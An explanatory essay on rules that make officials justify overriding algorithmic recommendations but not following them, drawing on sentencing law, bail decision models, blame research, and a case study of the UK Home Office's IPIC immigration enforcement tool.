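# Having to justify overriding an algorithm but not following it

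## What a one-sided justification rule is and why organisations write one

Many people who decide individual cases for courts, government agencies and companies are now given software that recommends a decision, such as whether to detain or release a defendant. They normally have the final say, but if they reject the recommendation, their organisation often requires them to explain why in writing, get a supervisor's approval or accept a later review of the case. They don't have to explain why they followed a recommendation.

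Suppose a caseworker has forty files to clear before the end of the day. Her screen shows a name, a few facts and a proposed action, with two buttons underneath. "Accept" closes the task and brings up the next file. "Reject" opens a form that she must fill in before she can move on. She has read the file and thinks the proposal is probably wrong. She is allowed to reject it, but that will take five minutes longer and her name will be on the explanation. The British Home Office has used screens much like this in immigration enforcement.

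The action on her screen is a recommendation, which means that a tool proposes it to a human decision-maker. A recommendation is distinct from the score or prediction behind it. A tool might estimate a 30 percent chance that a defendant will miss a court date, but somebody had to decide that 30 percent means "release with conditions", and data alone cannot settle that policy choice. An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation, whether the result is harsher or milder, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that staff override. A one-sided justification rule requires reasons, approval or review for an override but not for following the recommendation.

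### The forms the burden takes

From roughly the lightest to the heaviest, the burdens are these:

- A reason from a menu. The official ticks a box or picks from a drop-down list, which takes seconds. An intake form from the Maryland Department of Juvenile Services has boxes such as "Offense less serious than indicated by charge", and anyone who ticks "Other" has to specify.
- A written reason in the official's own words. New Jersey judges owe one when they depart from the recommendation they receive on whether to hold a defendant before trial.
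- A supervisor's approval. This costs time, and it also means telling one's boss that one disagrees with the system the boss's office has adopted.
- An audit flag. The override goes through, but the organisation logs it and may come back to it.
- A target for agreement with the tool. Staff then answer for their override rate as a whole, however good the reason in any one case.
- A ban on departing in one direction, so that staff may, for example, raise a risk level but never lower it.

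The order is only rough, because a supervisor who signs everything is a lighter burden than a long form, and an audit flag that nobody reads is hardly a burden at all. Organisations also combine these requirements. A checklist on juvenile detention from NCJFCJ (2021), the US association of juvenile and family court judges, recommends that anyone who overrides a risk assessment document the reason, that a supervisor approve each override, and that someone track how often overrides occur.

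Most of these are up-front burdens, which the official bears at every override, whatever happens later. She also faces a blame burden, an extra penalty that applies only if the override turns out badly. An audit flag can be both, since it is a small nuisance on the day and may become a serious matter a year later, when someone tries to find out who released a dangerous man.

### What organisations want from the rule

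A one-sided rule usually starts from a wish for consistency. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and described governments as adopting these tools in the hope of more accurate predictions, less bias and less variation between officials. An agency whose staff override the tool at will may get none of these benefits. A 2018 investigation, cited in R Street's *Why the ‘Culture’ of Juvenile Justice Needs to Change*, found that in four of the five California counties that used risk assessments for young people, probation officers recommended detention against the tool's advice to release, with override rates of 60 percent or higher. R Street, a think tank, suspects a problem of culture or a lack of buy-in. That may be right, but a badly set tool could also produce a high override rate.

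Another reason for the rule is to check prejudice and favouritism. An official has to write a reason she is willing to sign, which rules out reasons such as "I know his father". Several of the studies that Green reviews found that American judges often made more punitive decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the mechanisms that agencies already use but researchers have yet to evaluate, so whether they reduce this bias is an open question.

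Overrides can also serve as error reports. Sedgwick County's *2021 KDAI Override Report* shows that intake staff in the Kansas county departed from the state's detention instrument in 70 of 830 assessments, or 8 percent (11 percent excluding the 207 cases in which detention was mandatory). It breaks the overrides down by month and by reason, such as the involvement of a firearm. If the same reason keeps turning up, the instrument is probably missing something. But the county learns nothing comparable about the 760 assessments in which staff followed the instrument, so it cannot tell whether an officer agreed after weighing the file or because they were tired.

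Organisations also require reasons for overrides so that a person challenging a decision, and the court hearing the challenge, have a record of why it was made. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a trial judge did not give written reasons for departing from a recommendation to detain the defendant, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back so that the judge could supply them. The need for a record is a good argument for requiring reasons, but a weaker one for requiring them only for overrides, because a defendant jailed on a mistaken recommendation needs a record at least as much.

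### The legal habit behind it

One-sided justification rules predate software. Officials have long had to explain departures from a policy or guideline, and American federal sentencing is a well-developed example. The US Sentencing Commission publishes guidelines that give a range of months for each combination of offence and offender. *Imposition of a sentence* (2020), section 3553 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires the judge to state reasons in open court for every sentence. A judge who stays inside the range doesn't have to add anything unless the range spans more than 24 months, in which case she must also say why she chose that point within it. A judge who goes outside the range must give the specific reason and put it in writing on a standard form, and the court sends the record to the Commission.

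The gap between the two duties has grown. When the section took effect in November 1987, judges had to explain why they chose a particular point within any range, however narrow. Congress reduced that duty a month later. In 2003 it added the written statement for sentences outside the range and the reporting to the Commission.

The range was binding until 2005, when the U.S. Supreme Court made it advisory. The Court then had to decide how much explanation a departure needs. *Gall v. United States* (2007) concerned a man who had sold ecstasy for some months as a student, quit voluntarily, finished college and was working as a master carpenter when prosecutors charged him. The guidelines gave 30 to 37 months in prison. The judge gave him probation and explained why in a long statement at the hearing and a detailed memorandum. An appeals court overturned the sentence because it held that so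 large a departure required extraordinary circumstances, but the Supreme Court restored it. The Court held that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one, but that appeals courts may not insist on extraordinary circumstances or use a percentage formula to decide how much justification is required. The explanation is meant to make appeals meaningful and to promote the perception of fair sentencing.

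The Court lets appeals courts presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable, but does not let them presume that one outside it is unreasonable. Lorman (2007), a legal-education publisher, reported that under *Rita v. United States*, decided earlier that year, a sentence within the guidelines "will not necessarily require lengthy explanation". So a judge who stays in the range writes less and is safer on appeal.

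British public law, by contrast, forbids a public authority to fetter its discretion. The authority may have a policy, but it must remain genuinely willing to depart from it. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* lists this rule among the grounds on which courts review public authorities. A menu of reasons for overriding an algorithm hardly conflicts with the rule. A target for agreement with the algorithm might, and a ban on departing from it in one direction seems even harder to reconcile with the rule, unless the legislature imposed the ban.

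### When the default comes from a score

The sentencing rule works tolerably well partly because judges can read the reasoning behind a guideline and dispute it. While the range was still binding, the statute let a judge depart from it if she found a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately taken into consideration, and she could check this in the guidelines, policy statements and official commentary. A caseworker with a tool's recommendation often has no such commentary. She may know that a mother has just moved in with a sober and sensible sister, but not whether the tool's calculation already includes this. It is then hard for her to write honestly that the tool left this out.

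Even full knowledge of the inputs might not help her much. Williams points out that a machine-learning system relies on statistical inference, so it uses a factor because it correlates with the outcome, whether or not a person would call it a reason. She cites a marketing firm's finding that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. Suppose, absurdly, that a public decision depended on how someone had voted. A system that used sauce purchases might then be correct more often than a human official. If the official objected that sauce is irrelevant and a manager replied that the system is more often correct, both would be right in a sense, but neither would have answered the other. An official who must give reasons for rejecting such a recommendation has to argue against a correlation, with no reasoning to rebut.

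But people can check a score against what later happened, which they can't do with most guidelines. These checks provide the best evidence for restraining overrides. McCafferty, in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, compared the risk levels that the instrument produced for a statewide sample of young people in Ohio with the levels after staff had adjusted them. Both predicted reoffending, but the unadjusted levels predicted it better. Parent et al. (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, cite earlier studies that found similar results for another youth assessment.

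These results matter a good deal if the official's job is to predict reoffending, but the job is often wider. Green notes that pretrial risk assessments leave out some of what a judge must balance. An officer who departs from a score because a boy is suicidal or has no home to go to may make a less accurate prediction but a better decision. A prejudiced officer harms the people on her own list, whereas a flaw in a tool, as Williams observes, affects everyone the tool assesses. The more firmly an agency discourages overrides, the fewer people can stop such a flaw from affecting decisions.

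### Deference and blame

The obvious worry about such rules is deference, which means following a recommendation that one would have rejected on one's own reading of the case. The five minutes and the form will not sway a caseworker who is sure the tool is wrong about something serious, but they may well sway her in a marginal case, where a little extra effort can change the decision. How much they do so is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because people also follow machines for other reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. In a study that Green cites, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate, though no rule obliged them to follow it. The log looks the same whether an officer believes the machine or doubts it and clicks "accept" anyway.

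The other worry is about who is blamed when a decision goes wrong. An official who overrode the tool has left a signed explanation of her mistake, while one who followed a flawed recommendation can point to the tool. If that protection is reliable, it gives staff a reason to follow the tool even when the override form is short.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how people assign blame after accidents in automated systems. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, because their instruments led them to think there was too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed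 to know, and managers had ignored clogged filters for weeks, but the headlines blamed human error.

Those operators had overridden the machine, so their case fits the idea that overriding is dangerous and following is safe. Other cases don't fit it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, failed to brake. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges, though investigators found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off. In Detroit, as Green recounts, police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, who had followed the machine, and the chief said the failure was in the investigation,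 not the technology. By contrast, when the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while displaying that it had delivered nothing, technicians believed the display and repeated the dose, but the manufacturer got the blame.

Elish offers some explanations for the difference. The Therac-25 accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had traced the fault, whereas crumple zones tend to form when an accident is first publicised. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was patients complaining of pain. Most bad office decisions never reach a newspaper, though the death of a child or a murder by a released prisoner certainly will. And the caseworker, unlike the technician, had the file in front of her, so someone can always say she should have seen the problem.

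Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, and none of them involved an official who had to justify only overrides. They don't show which way fear of blame would push such an official. If following a recommendation usually protects the person who follows it, fear of blame gives the caseworker another reason to choose "accept", besides avoiding the effort of filling in the form. If agencies treat her as the Detroit police treated their detective, "accept" is also risky, and the same fear might make her check the file again.

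## How a cost on disagreement changes decisions

Having to fill out a form or fearing blame affects an official's decision more or less depending on how sure she is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this mathematically, with a judge deciding on bail as the main example.

The judge can release the defendant, which is the risky action, or detain him, which is the safe one. If released, he would return to court and commit no crime in the good state, but would abscond or offend in the bad state. The judge doesn't know which state she is in, so she can make two kinds of mistake. Detaining a defendant who would have returned and committed no crime costs c_I, and releasing one who absconds or offends costs c_II. In the basic model, the judge and the organisation that supplies the tool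 agree on how large these costs are.

Call her estimate of the risk p. If she releases him, she expects a loss of p × c_II. If she detains him, she expects a loss of (1 − p) × c_I. Releasing is at least as good as detaining as long as

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

Suppose a wrong release is four times as bad as a needless detention, so c_I is 1 and c_II is 4. The limit is then 1/5, and she should release anyone whose risk is 20 percent or less.

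Now a tool recommends detention. The recommendation is evidence, since the tool draws on a large database of past defendants that she has never seen, and a sensible judge will raise her estimate of the risk. That part does no harm. But she also knows that if she releases him anyway and he commits a crime, she will be in more trouble than if the tool had agreed with her. McLaughlin and Spiess represent this as an extra loss, Δ_II, which she bears only if she overrode a "detain" recommendation and turned out to be wrong. This is the blame burden in algebraic form. Her expected loss from releasing him becomes p × (c_II + Δ_II), and her limit falls to

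c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

If Δ_II is 5, the limit is 1/10. A judge who has allowed for the recommendation and still estimates the risk at 15 percent would have released this man under the old limit, but now she detains him. This is the worse choice by the organisation's own measure, because releasing him carries an expected loss of 0.6 and detaining him one of 0.85.

The burden changes the judge's decision only in marginal cases, here those where she puts the risk between 10 and 20 percent. She still releases a man she puts at 5 percent, and she would have detained one at 30 percent anyway. The organisation loses almost nothing when she defers to the algorithm at 19 percent. At just over 10 percent it loses about 0.5 per case, or half the loss from a needless detention.

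A judge who detains a man against a "release" recommendation can also bear an extra loss, Δ_I, if he would have behaved. Her limit then rises to (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I), and she releases people she would otherwise have detained. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that Δ_I is often the smaller of the two extra losses, because nobody sees how a detained man would have behaved if released. Similarly, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued for malpractice. So a rule that demands the same form for every override may still push staff towards caution, because they are more likely to be blamed later for too little caution than for too much.

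Some of this cost may exist without any rule. Psychologists have found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, measured from some reference point. If the recommendation sets that point, the judge behaves exactly as if she faced a blame burden. With the error costs above, a Δ_II of 5 describes a judge who feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains. Staff might therefore still defer more than they should after an organisation abolished its override form. The economist Alex Albright has used Kentucky's bail decisions to study how much real judges respond to blame.

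### A cost at every override

McLaughlin and Spiess cover up-front burdens, such as the five-minute form, in a variant of their model where every override has a fixed cost. Call it k. Releasing a man against a "detain" recommendation now costs p × c_II + k, and the limit becomes

(c_I − k) / (c_I + c_II)

If k is 0.25, a quarter of the harm of a needless detention, the limit is 15 percent and the judge in the example is exactly at it. A blame burden of about 1.67 would set the same limit, since a 15 percent chance of losing 1.67 is an expected loss of 0.25.

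The two burdens have different effects when the official is certain. A judge who is sure that a man is harmless has no blame to fear, so she will release him however large Δ_II is. But she still has to spend five minutes on the form, and if k is larger than c_I, she will detain him even though she knows it is a mistake. Paperwork can outweigh a needless detention because the decision depends on how much each matters to the person making it, and a tired clerk may give little weight to a stranger's harm. McLaughlin and Spiess think this variant is less realistic for blame and loss aversion, but say that it fits a designer who puts a burden on every deviation, which is what a one-sided justification rule does.

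An official who overrides the algorithm has to read the file as well as fill in the form. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person either accepts an AI's answer or works the problem out herself. That effort can make it rational to accept the AI's answer even when her own would be more likely to be right. An official in this position would accept the algorithm's answer without working through the file, so she would never reach the point of filling in the form.

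### When most overrides are wrong

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in both versions of the model, the organisation's expected losses rise or stay the same as the burden of blame for overrides grows. If the burden is very heavy and the tool has much less information than the judge, the organisation would do better to give her no recommendation.

But their assumptions more or less guarantee this result. The judge in the model estimates risks correctly and weighs the two errors as the organisation does, so every override she makes is worth making. Green, however, concluded from several experiments that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm. But De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that child-abuse hotline staff were less likely to follow a tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

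A count of errors shows how much depends on this. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A strong team catches 60 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 18 sound ones. A weak team catches 20 and mistakenly rejects 45. The organisation then introduces a burden that halves both kinds of override. (The half cases are averages.)

| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors accepted | Total errors | Agreement with the tool |
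|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team, no burden | 60 | 18 | 40 | 58 | 92.2% |
| Strong team, burden | 30 | 9 | 70 | 79 | 96.1% |
| Weak team, no burden | 20 | 45 | 80 | 125 | 93.5% |
| Weak team, burden | 10 | 22.5 | 90 | 112.5 | 96.75% |

The burden adds 21 errors to the strong team's total and removes 12.5 from the weak team's. If all errors are equally serious and the burden reduces right and wrong overrides by the same proportion, it helps only when most overrides are wrong.

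But if halving the weak team's overrides reduces its errors, banning them would reduce its errors further. With no overrides, both teams would make 100 errors, all of them the tool's own, and halving the overrides moves each team only halfway to that number. Judged on errors alone, a burden that stops right and wrong overrides equally is never the best policy.

A better argument is that the burden may deter hesitant officials more than confident ones. If confident officials are usually right, the burden will stop wrong overrides first. Suppose it stopped 12 of the strong team's 18 wrong overrides and only 6 of its 60 right ones. The team's errors would fall from 58 to 52, even though more than three-quarters of its overrides had been right.

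Having to fill in a form to override the tool discourages officers who are unsure that it is wrong. This is probably the best case for requiring reasons only for overrides, but it depends on confident officers being more accurate, and a prejudiced officer may be very sure of himself. The form also discourages officers who are busy or who dread a conversation with their supervisor, and neither reason has much to do with whether the tool is wrong about the file.

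The count changes again if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations were to detain, and a wrong release is again four times as bad as a needless detention. The strong team's 60 right overrides prevent 60 needless detentions, but its 18 wrong ones do as much harm as 72, so the organisation would be slightly better off without them. With that weighting, releases against the tool's advice have to be right at least 80 percent of the time to be worth making, and the strong team's are right 77 percent of the time. If the tool had recommended release every time, the team's overrides would be detentions. The 60 right ones would then prevent as much harm as 240 needless detentions, and the 18 wrong ones would add only 18. An organisation therefore can't judge a burden without knowing in which direction its staff override.

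Overrides can also help in one part of a job and hurt in another. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants overrode 71 percent of a tool's recommendations and profitability fell by 5.77 percent. Yet the overrides raised profitability for newer products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the tool had little sales history for them. Requiring a form for every override would have discouraged the useful ones too.

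McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that a burden can also help when the official's values differ from the organisation's. A judge who counts a needless detention as 2 instead of 1 will release people up to a risk of 33 percent. A blame burden of 4 lowers her threshold to the organisation's 20 percent. The same burden lowers the threshold to 11 percent for a colleague who already agreed with the organisation.

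### What override records miss

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff resemble the strong team or the weak one will probably look at its override records. But once staff have to justify overrides, both teams agree with the tool more often, even though one team performs worse than before and the other better. A manager who takes agreement as a sign that the tool is working would be satisfied with both teams.

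Reading the forms helps somewhat. If the reviewer can find out what happened afterwards, she will see that most of the strong team's overrides were right and most of the weak team's were wrong. But like Sedgwick County's report, the forms leave out the errors that staff accepted, which rise from 40 to 70 in the strong team. The strong team's original 78 forms would look much the same if the tool had been wrong 300 times instead of 100 and staff had missed the extra 200.

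Medical researchers face the same problem in discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and give a further test only to the patients on whom the two disagree, so they don't catch the mistakes that both tests share. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against the method because it gives biased estimates.

Usage statistics can be misleading. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes a method for measuring how companies use AI, but acknowledges that the method would give its highest scores to staff who approve everything unread, because their records show high completion, few escalations and no overrides.

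One answer is to audit a sample of agreements, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among known remedies. An auditor who randomly checked 100 recommendations that the strong team accepted would find about four errors before the burden and about seven after it. The auditor would still have to weigh these errors against the wrong overrides that the burden had prevented. For the weak team, the burden increases accepted errors even though it reduces total errors.

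### Changing the recommendations instead

McLaughlin and Spiess take the blame burden as given and ask what the tool's designer can do about it. One remedy is to issue fewer of the recommendations that people are reluctant to reject. If judges are too reluctant to overrule "detain", the tool should recommend release in some cases where it would otherwise recommend detention. Another remedy is to give no recommendation in the cases where the tool is least certain, so that judges decide for themselves and have nothing to override.

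They illustrate both remedies with an artificial example in which the judge sees one random number between 0 and 1, the tool receives another, and the defendant is a bad risk if the two add up to 1 or more. Without a blame burden, the best tool recommends detention whenever its number is above 0.5. With the error costs used above and a Δ_II of 5, the best cut-off under their formulas is about 0.515, which undoes only about 3 percent of the damage.

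Letting the tool stay silent helps far more in the same example. A tool that can say "release", "detain" or nothing cuts the expected loss by about a third. The reduction would be almost as large without any blame burden, because having three possible outputs instead of two gives the judge more of the tool's information. The burden itself raises the expected loss by only about 3 percent. McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to matter more where outcomes are harder to predict, as they surely are in a real bail hearing compared with this example, which uses the sum of two numbers.

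McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) later tested recommendations of this kind on people in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Each of 1,083 participants made 25 hiring decisions. The participants knew which role each imaginary applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. People working alone got 69.5 percent of decisions right. With an algorithm that always recommended the choice most likely to be correct, they got 76.2 percent right. When the designers withheld its recommendation for some personality types, the figure rose to 78.8 percent.

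The best result, 81.6 percent, came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation but ignored engineering applicants when calculating it, because participants already knew that all engineering applicants were good. Participants overrode this algorithm in 25.6 percent of cases and the one that always recommended the likeliest answer in 19.7 percent. A manager who judged the two by their override rates would have picked the wrong one. However, participants faced no penalty for overriding, so the experiment doesn't show how well these designs work when there is one.

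Withholding advice also changes how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For some of them, the adviser occasionally replied that it had no advice. Among people who rated their own expertise highly, these abstentions raised acceptance of later advice from 38.2 to 53.3 percent. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm, but abstentions by a less reliable tool might make the more confident staff too trusting.

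Adjusting the recommendations also has a limit if staff and the designer want different things. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, modelled a tool that adjusts its recommendations to steer a judge whose aims differ from its designer's. Once the judge realises this, the judge can learn only a rough range for the right decision from the tool.

The model of the bail judge makes two assumptions that matter for the rules. It assumes that she interprets the recommendation correctly, which is doubtful if the designer has moved the cut-off without telling her. It also assumes that her knowledge is fixed. If having to write a reason makes her go back to the file, the form might improve her decision as well as discourage her from overriding.

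The model also leaves out any blame for following a bad recommendation. With Δ_II still at 5, a penalty of 1.25 for needlessly detaining someone on the tool's advice would bring the judge's limit back up to 20 percent. Any two penalties would keep the limit there if they had the same ratio as the harms, which here is four to one. But nobody can observe that a detained person would have behaved if released, so a judge would rarely face the penalty for needless detention.

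## UK immigration enforcement: explaining rejections but not acceptances

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out people liable to removal from the country and recommend the next enforcement step against them. Caseworkers have to give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint that the London campaign group filed in August 2025 with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The complaint draws on internal manuals that the Home Office released with heavy redactions.

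IPIC runs on "business rules" rather than machine learning. Each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions. The software applies a rule to as many records as possible and returns the matches in order of priority. In several versions, staff can filter the list, for instance by age or nationality, and the Home Office's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights. The records cover travel documents, past detention, offences, associations with other people, and markers of ill health or vulnerability. The Home Office piloted three rules in 2016, tested a live version in October 2018 and has added more rules since 2019.

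The Home Office has never published a list of what IPIC recommends, but Privacy International identified six areas from the manuals. The first is preparing people for removal. The next three cover EU citizens whose applications to stay have failed, people who have absconded, and people who must report regularly to the authorities, some of whom IPIC recommends for detention when they next report. In the fifth, IPIC selects people whose details the Home Office may pass to the health service or the benefits department. In the sixth and mildest, it recommends that people report digitally.

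A bail tool recommends release for some defendants and detention for others, so a judge can override it in either direction. IPIC only recommends that the Home Office take action. If its rules don't select a person, it doesn't send caseworkers a recommendation to leave that person alone. Rejecting a recommendation therefore nearly always spares someone an enforcement step, so any requirement to explain rejections adds work to the more lenient choice.

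### The caseworker's screen

A manager sets up a working group for one type of enforcement step and assigns caseworkers to it. When a caseworker opens a recommendation, she sees tabs for the person's details, documents, reporting status, family status, vulnerability, harm and barriers to removal, such as a pending asylum claim. Some of the manuals tell her to check two other Home Office databases before she decides. She can then accept the recommendation, reject it or, in most versions, put it on hold.

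Accepting a recommendation is the only response that doesn't require an official to give a reason, and at least one version of the tool has nowhere to enter one. To reject a recommendation, the official must choose from a drop-down menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". In the version for removals, the Home Office redacted every option on the menu except "reason not listed", and adding an explanation in a text box is optional. In the version for sharing people's details with other agencies, officials apparently have to write an explanation if their reason isn't on the list. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason, such as wanting to refer it to a manager.

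Rejecting a recommendation also creates some extra work. The removals manual tells the caseworker to update the other databases so that IPIC won't recommend the same person again and the case won't go elsewhere in the future.

In four of the six versions, staff have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International argues that this discourages proper scrutiny. The limit for acceptances may be shorter because somebody has to act on an accepted case and can't wait three weeks to see if it is reversed. But staff still have four times as long to put a person back on the enforcement list as to take one off it. The manual for digital reporting also says that staff should change an acceptance only if they have made a mistake, and gives no guidance on when to reverse a rejection.

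A rejection probably takes only a few minutes, even with the database updates. Accepting can create work too. In the digital reporting version, somebody then has to set the person up on the system, which may well take longer than filling in a menu. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) describes accepting as "so much easier and less work", which is true of the on-screen step but perhaps not of the whole job. Still, setting someone up is ordinary casework and doesn't require anyone to defend a judgement.

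Under the manual, a caseworker checks the other databases before accepting or rejecting. But an acceptance leaves no reason on file, so a manager can't tell from it whether she opened those databases or only glanced at the name. A caseworker with a long queue can save far more time by skipping the checks and accepting than by avoiding the menu.

### Fault reports or nudges

The Home Office says in the manuals that it collects reasons for rejections to help find faults in the rules and data. This makes sense for a system built from written rules. If twenty caseworkers give the same out-of-date entry as their reason for a rejection, somebody can find the rule or data field responsible and correct it. That would be much harder with a statistical score.

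The Home Office's own evaluation of IPIC found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often and recommended changing the list of reasons, which suggests that the menu was not serving this purpose well. If a caseworker picks "not listed" and leaves the optional box empty, she has still had to stop and justify herself, but the people who maintain the rules learn almost nothing. Reasons for rejections also cannot reveal the cases in which a rule picked the wrong person and the caseworker agreed. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from its rules once a year, which might catch some of these cases.

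It defended the design at more length to the regulator, in statements that the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes. It said that there are no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject any they consider inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. By its account, IPIC saves staff from searching for the next suitable case and leaves them more time for casework.

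Privacy International calls the required reason and the unequal time limits "design nudges" and argues that they encourage rubber-stamping, particularly while the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog. It adds that acceptance should get more scrutiny than rejection because it is usually the choice that harms the person. This second argument would apply even if no caseworker ever accepted a recommendation to avoid giving a reason, since the Home Office would still have a written reason for leaving a person alone and none for taking action against her.

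The two accounts are partly compatible, because an office can sincerely tell its staff to reject bad recommendations and still make rejecting them slightly more trouble than accepting them. The Home Office's stronger argument is that an acceptance is only one step in a longer process. A mistaken acceptance may do little harm if another official later looks at the case afresh, but it may reach the final decision if that official assumes the first one has already checked it. Before detaining someone, the Home Office has to weigh how long removal is likely to take, what risk the person poses to the public and how vulnerable the person is. The manuals tell caseworkers to accept a recommendation only if it is appropriate, but Privacy International found no guidance in them on how to weigh these factors.

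There is a little evidence about which recommendations staff reject, from the law firm Duncan Lewis, which searched its clients' Home Office files for references to IPIC. The details are confidential, but Privacy International says the rejections were in clear-cut cases, where the person needed an emergency travel document or had an obvious barrier to removal, and takes this as a sign of superficial review. The pattern would fit if the small effort of explaining a rejection deterred staff in marginal cases but not in obvious ones. It would also fit if IPIC's mistakes were mostly obvious, or if caseworkers examined marginal cases carefully and agreed with the recommendation. A few files from one firm aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

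### "Too many" rejections

In the version for sharing people's details with other agencies, accepting a recommendation means that the person's case is suitable for sharing. A hospital might then charge her for past treatment, or the benefits department might stop her payments. When caseworkers have finished a batch, a manager has to sample both the accepted and the rejected cases and can reverse either decision. According to the manual, managers should also alert the team responsible for the rules if "too many cases have been rejected".

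Managers must report a high number of rejections, but it is unclear how many count as high. The instruction fits the Home Office's explanation quite well, because a sudden run of rejections is a good sign that a rule has gone wrong, and the report goes to the people who can fix it. It doesn't set a target for agreement. But a caseworker who knows about the instruction may not see it as a neutral technical matter, especially if she doesn't know the limit. Privacy International describes no matching instruction for batches in which staff accepted everything, although complete acceptance might equally mean that nobody was reading the files.

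However, this version samples acceptances, which one-sided justification rules normally don't do. This is probably because of the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office had treated long-settled residents from Commonwealth countries as illegal immigrants. The directorate that runs these sanctions suspended them in April 2018 and brought them back three months later with new safeguards. Managers later told the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who audits the Home Office's immigration work, that a "triple lock" protected people with permission to stay. The three safeguards were the business rules, a monthly check of 100 sampled cases and a manual check of each match before another department considered a sanction.

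So the Home Office can check acceptances when it is worried about them. But the sample is small, and Privacy International notes that the managers doing the checking seem to have no more training or information than the caseworkers. In the digital reporting version, the only assurance is reports on people whose recommendations have already gone through, and several other manuals mention none.

### How often caseworkers reject

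IPIC's override rate is not public. The Home Office could presumably work it out, since managers can produce reports on all activity under a rule over periods from a week to six months. The system keeps each recommendation for at least five years, and staff can look up a person to see whether a colleague accepted, rejected or held the recommendation, and when. If a caseworker rejected a man's detention and he later committed a serious crime, the rejection would be easy to find, as would an acceptance that led to the detention of someone entitled to be in the country. The Home Office has released nothing that shows whether it has ever disciplined a caseworker over either kind of decision.

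The nearest thing to a figure is the internal evaluation's mention of an "increased accepted rate" compared with the Home Office's previous processes, but the released extract gives no number. Privacy International reads the phrase as a sign of rubber-stamping. Staff would accept more cases if the screen made them less careful, but they would also rightly accept more if IPIC succeeded in its purpose of finding more suitable ones. Separating these explanations would mean checking a sample of accepted cases from both the old and new processes, or requiring reasons for acceptances in some teams but not others. The override rate alone would not be enough, just as rising agreement with the tool can't show whether a team is strong or weak, because agreement rises in both when overriding takes more effort.

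### Approval for taking off an ankle tag

The Home Office also built the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommended what should happen at reviews of people tracked by GPS while on immigration bail. It began using the tool in November 2022 as a stopgap until IPIC could do the job. When someone faces deportation, usually after a criminal conviction, the law requires the Home Office to monitor them electronically unless that would be impractical or breach their human rights. The Home Office reviews each case at least every three months.

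According to Privacy International, the only source for much of what follows, the caseworker fills in a form about the person's health, compliance with bail and prospects of removal. The tool also calculates a "harm score" from the person's offence, which sets a minimum period on each device. Someone who has served a six-year sentence, for example, would typically spend 12 months on an ankle tag and then 30 months on a handheld tracker. The tool recommends either keeping the ankle tag (red) or moving the person to the handheld tracker (green). The Home Office treats the tracker as less intrusive, although it also records the person's location around the clock and requires a fingerprint several times a day.

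A caseworker who disagrees has to select an option to record the rejection, much as in IPIC. Whether or not the caseworker disagrees, every move to the handheld tracker also needs approval from an authorising officer, who can send the case back. A decision to keep the ankle tag may get some feedback from quality checks, but the manuals mention no approval for it.

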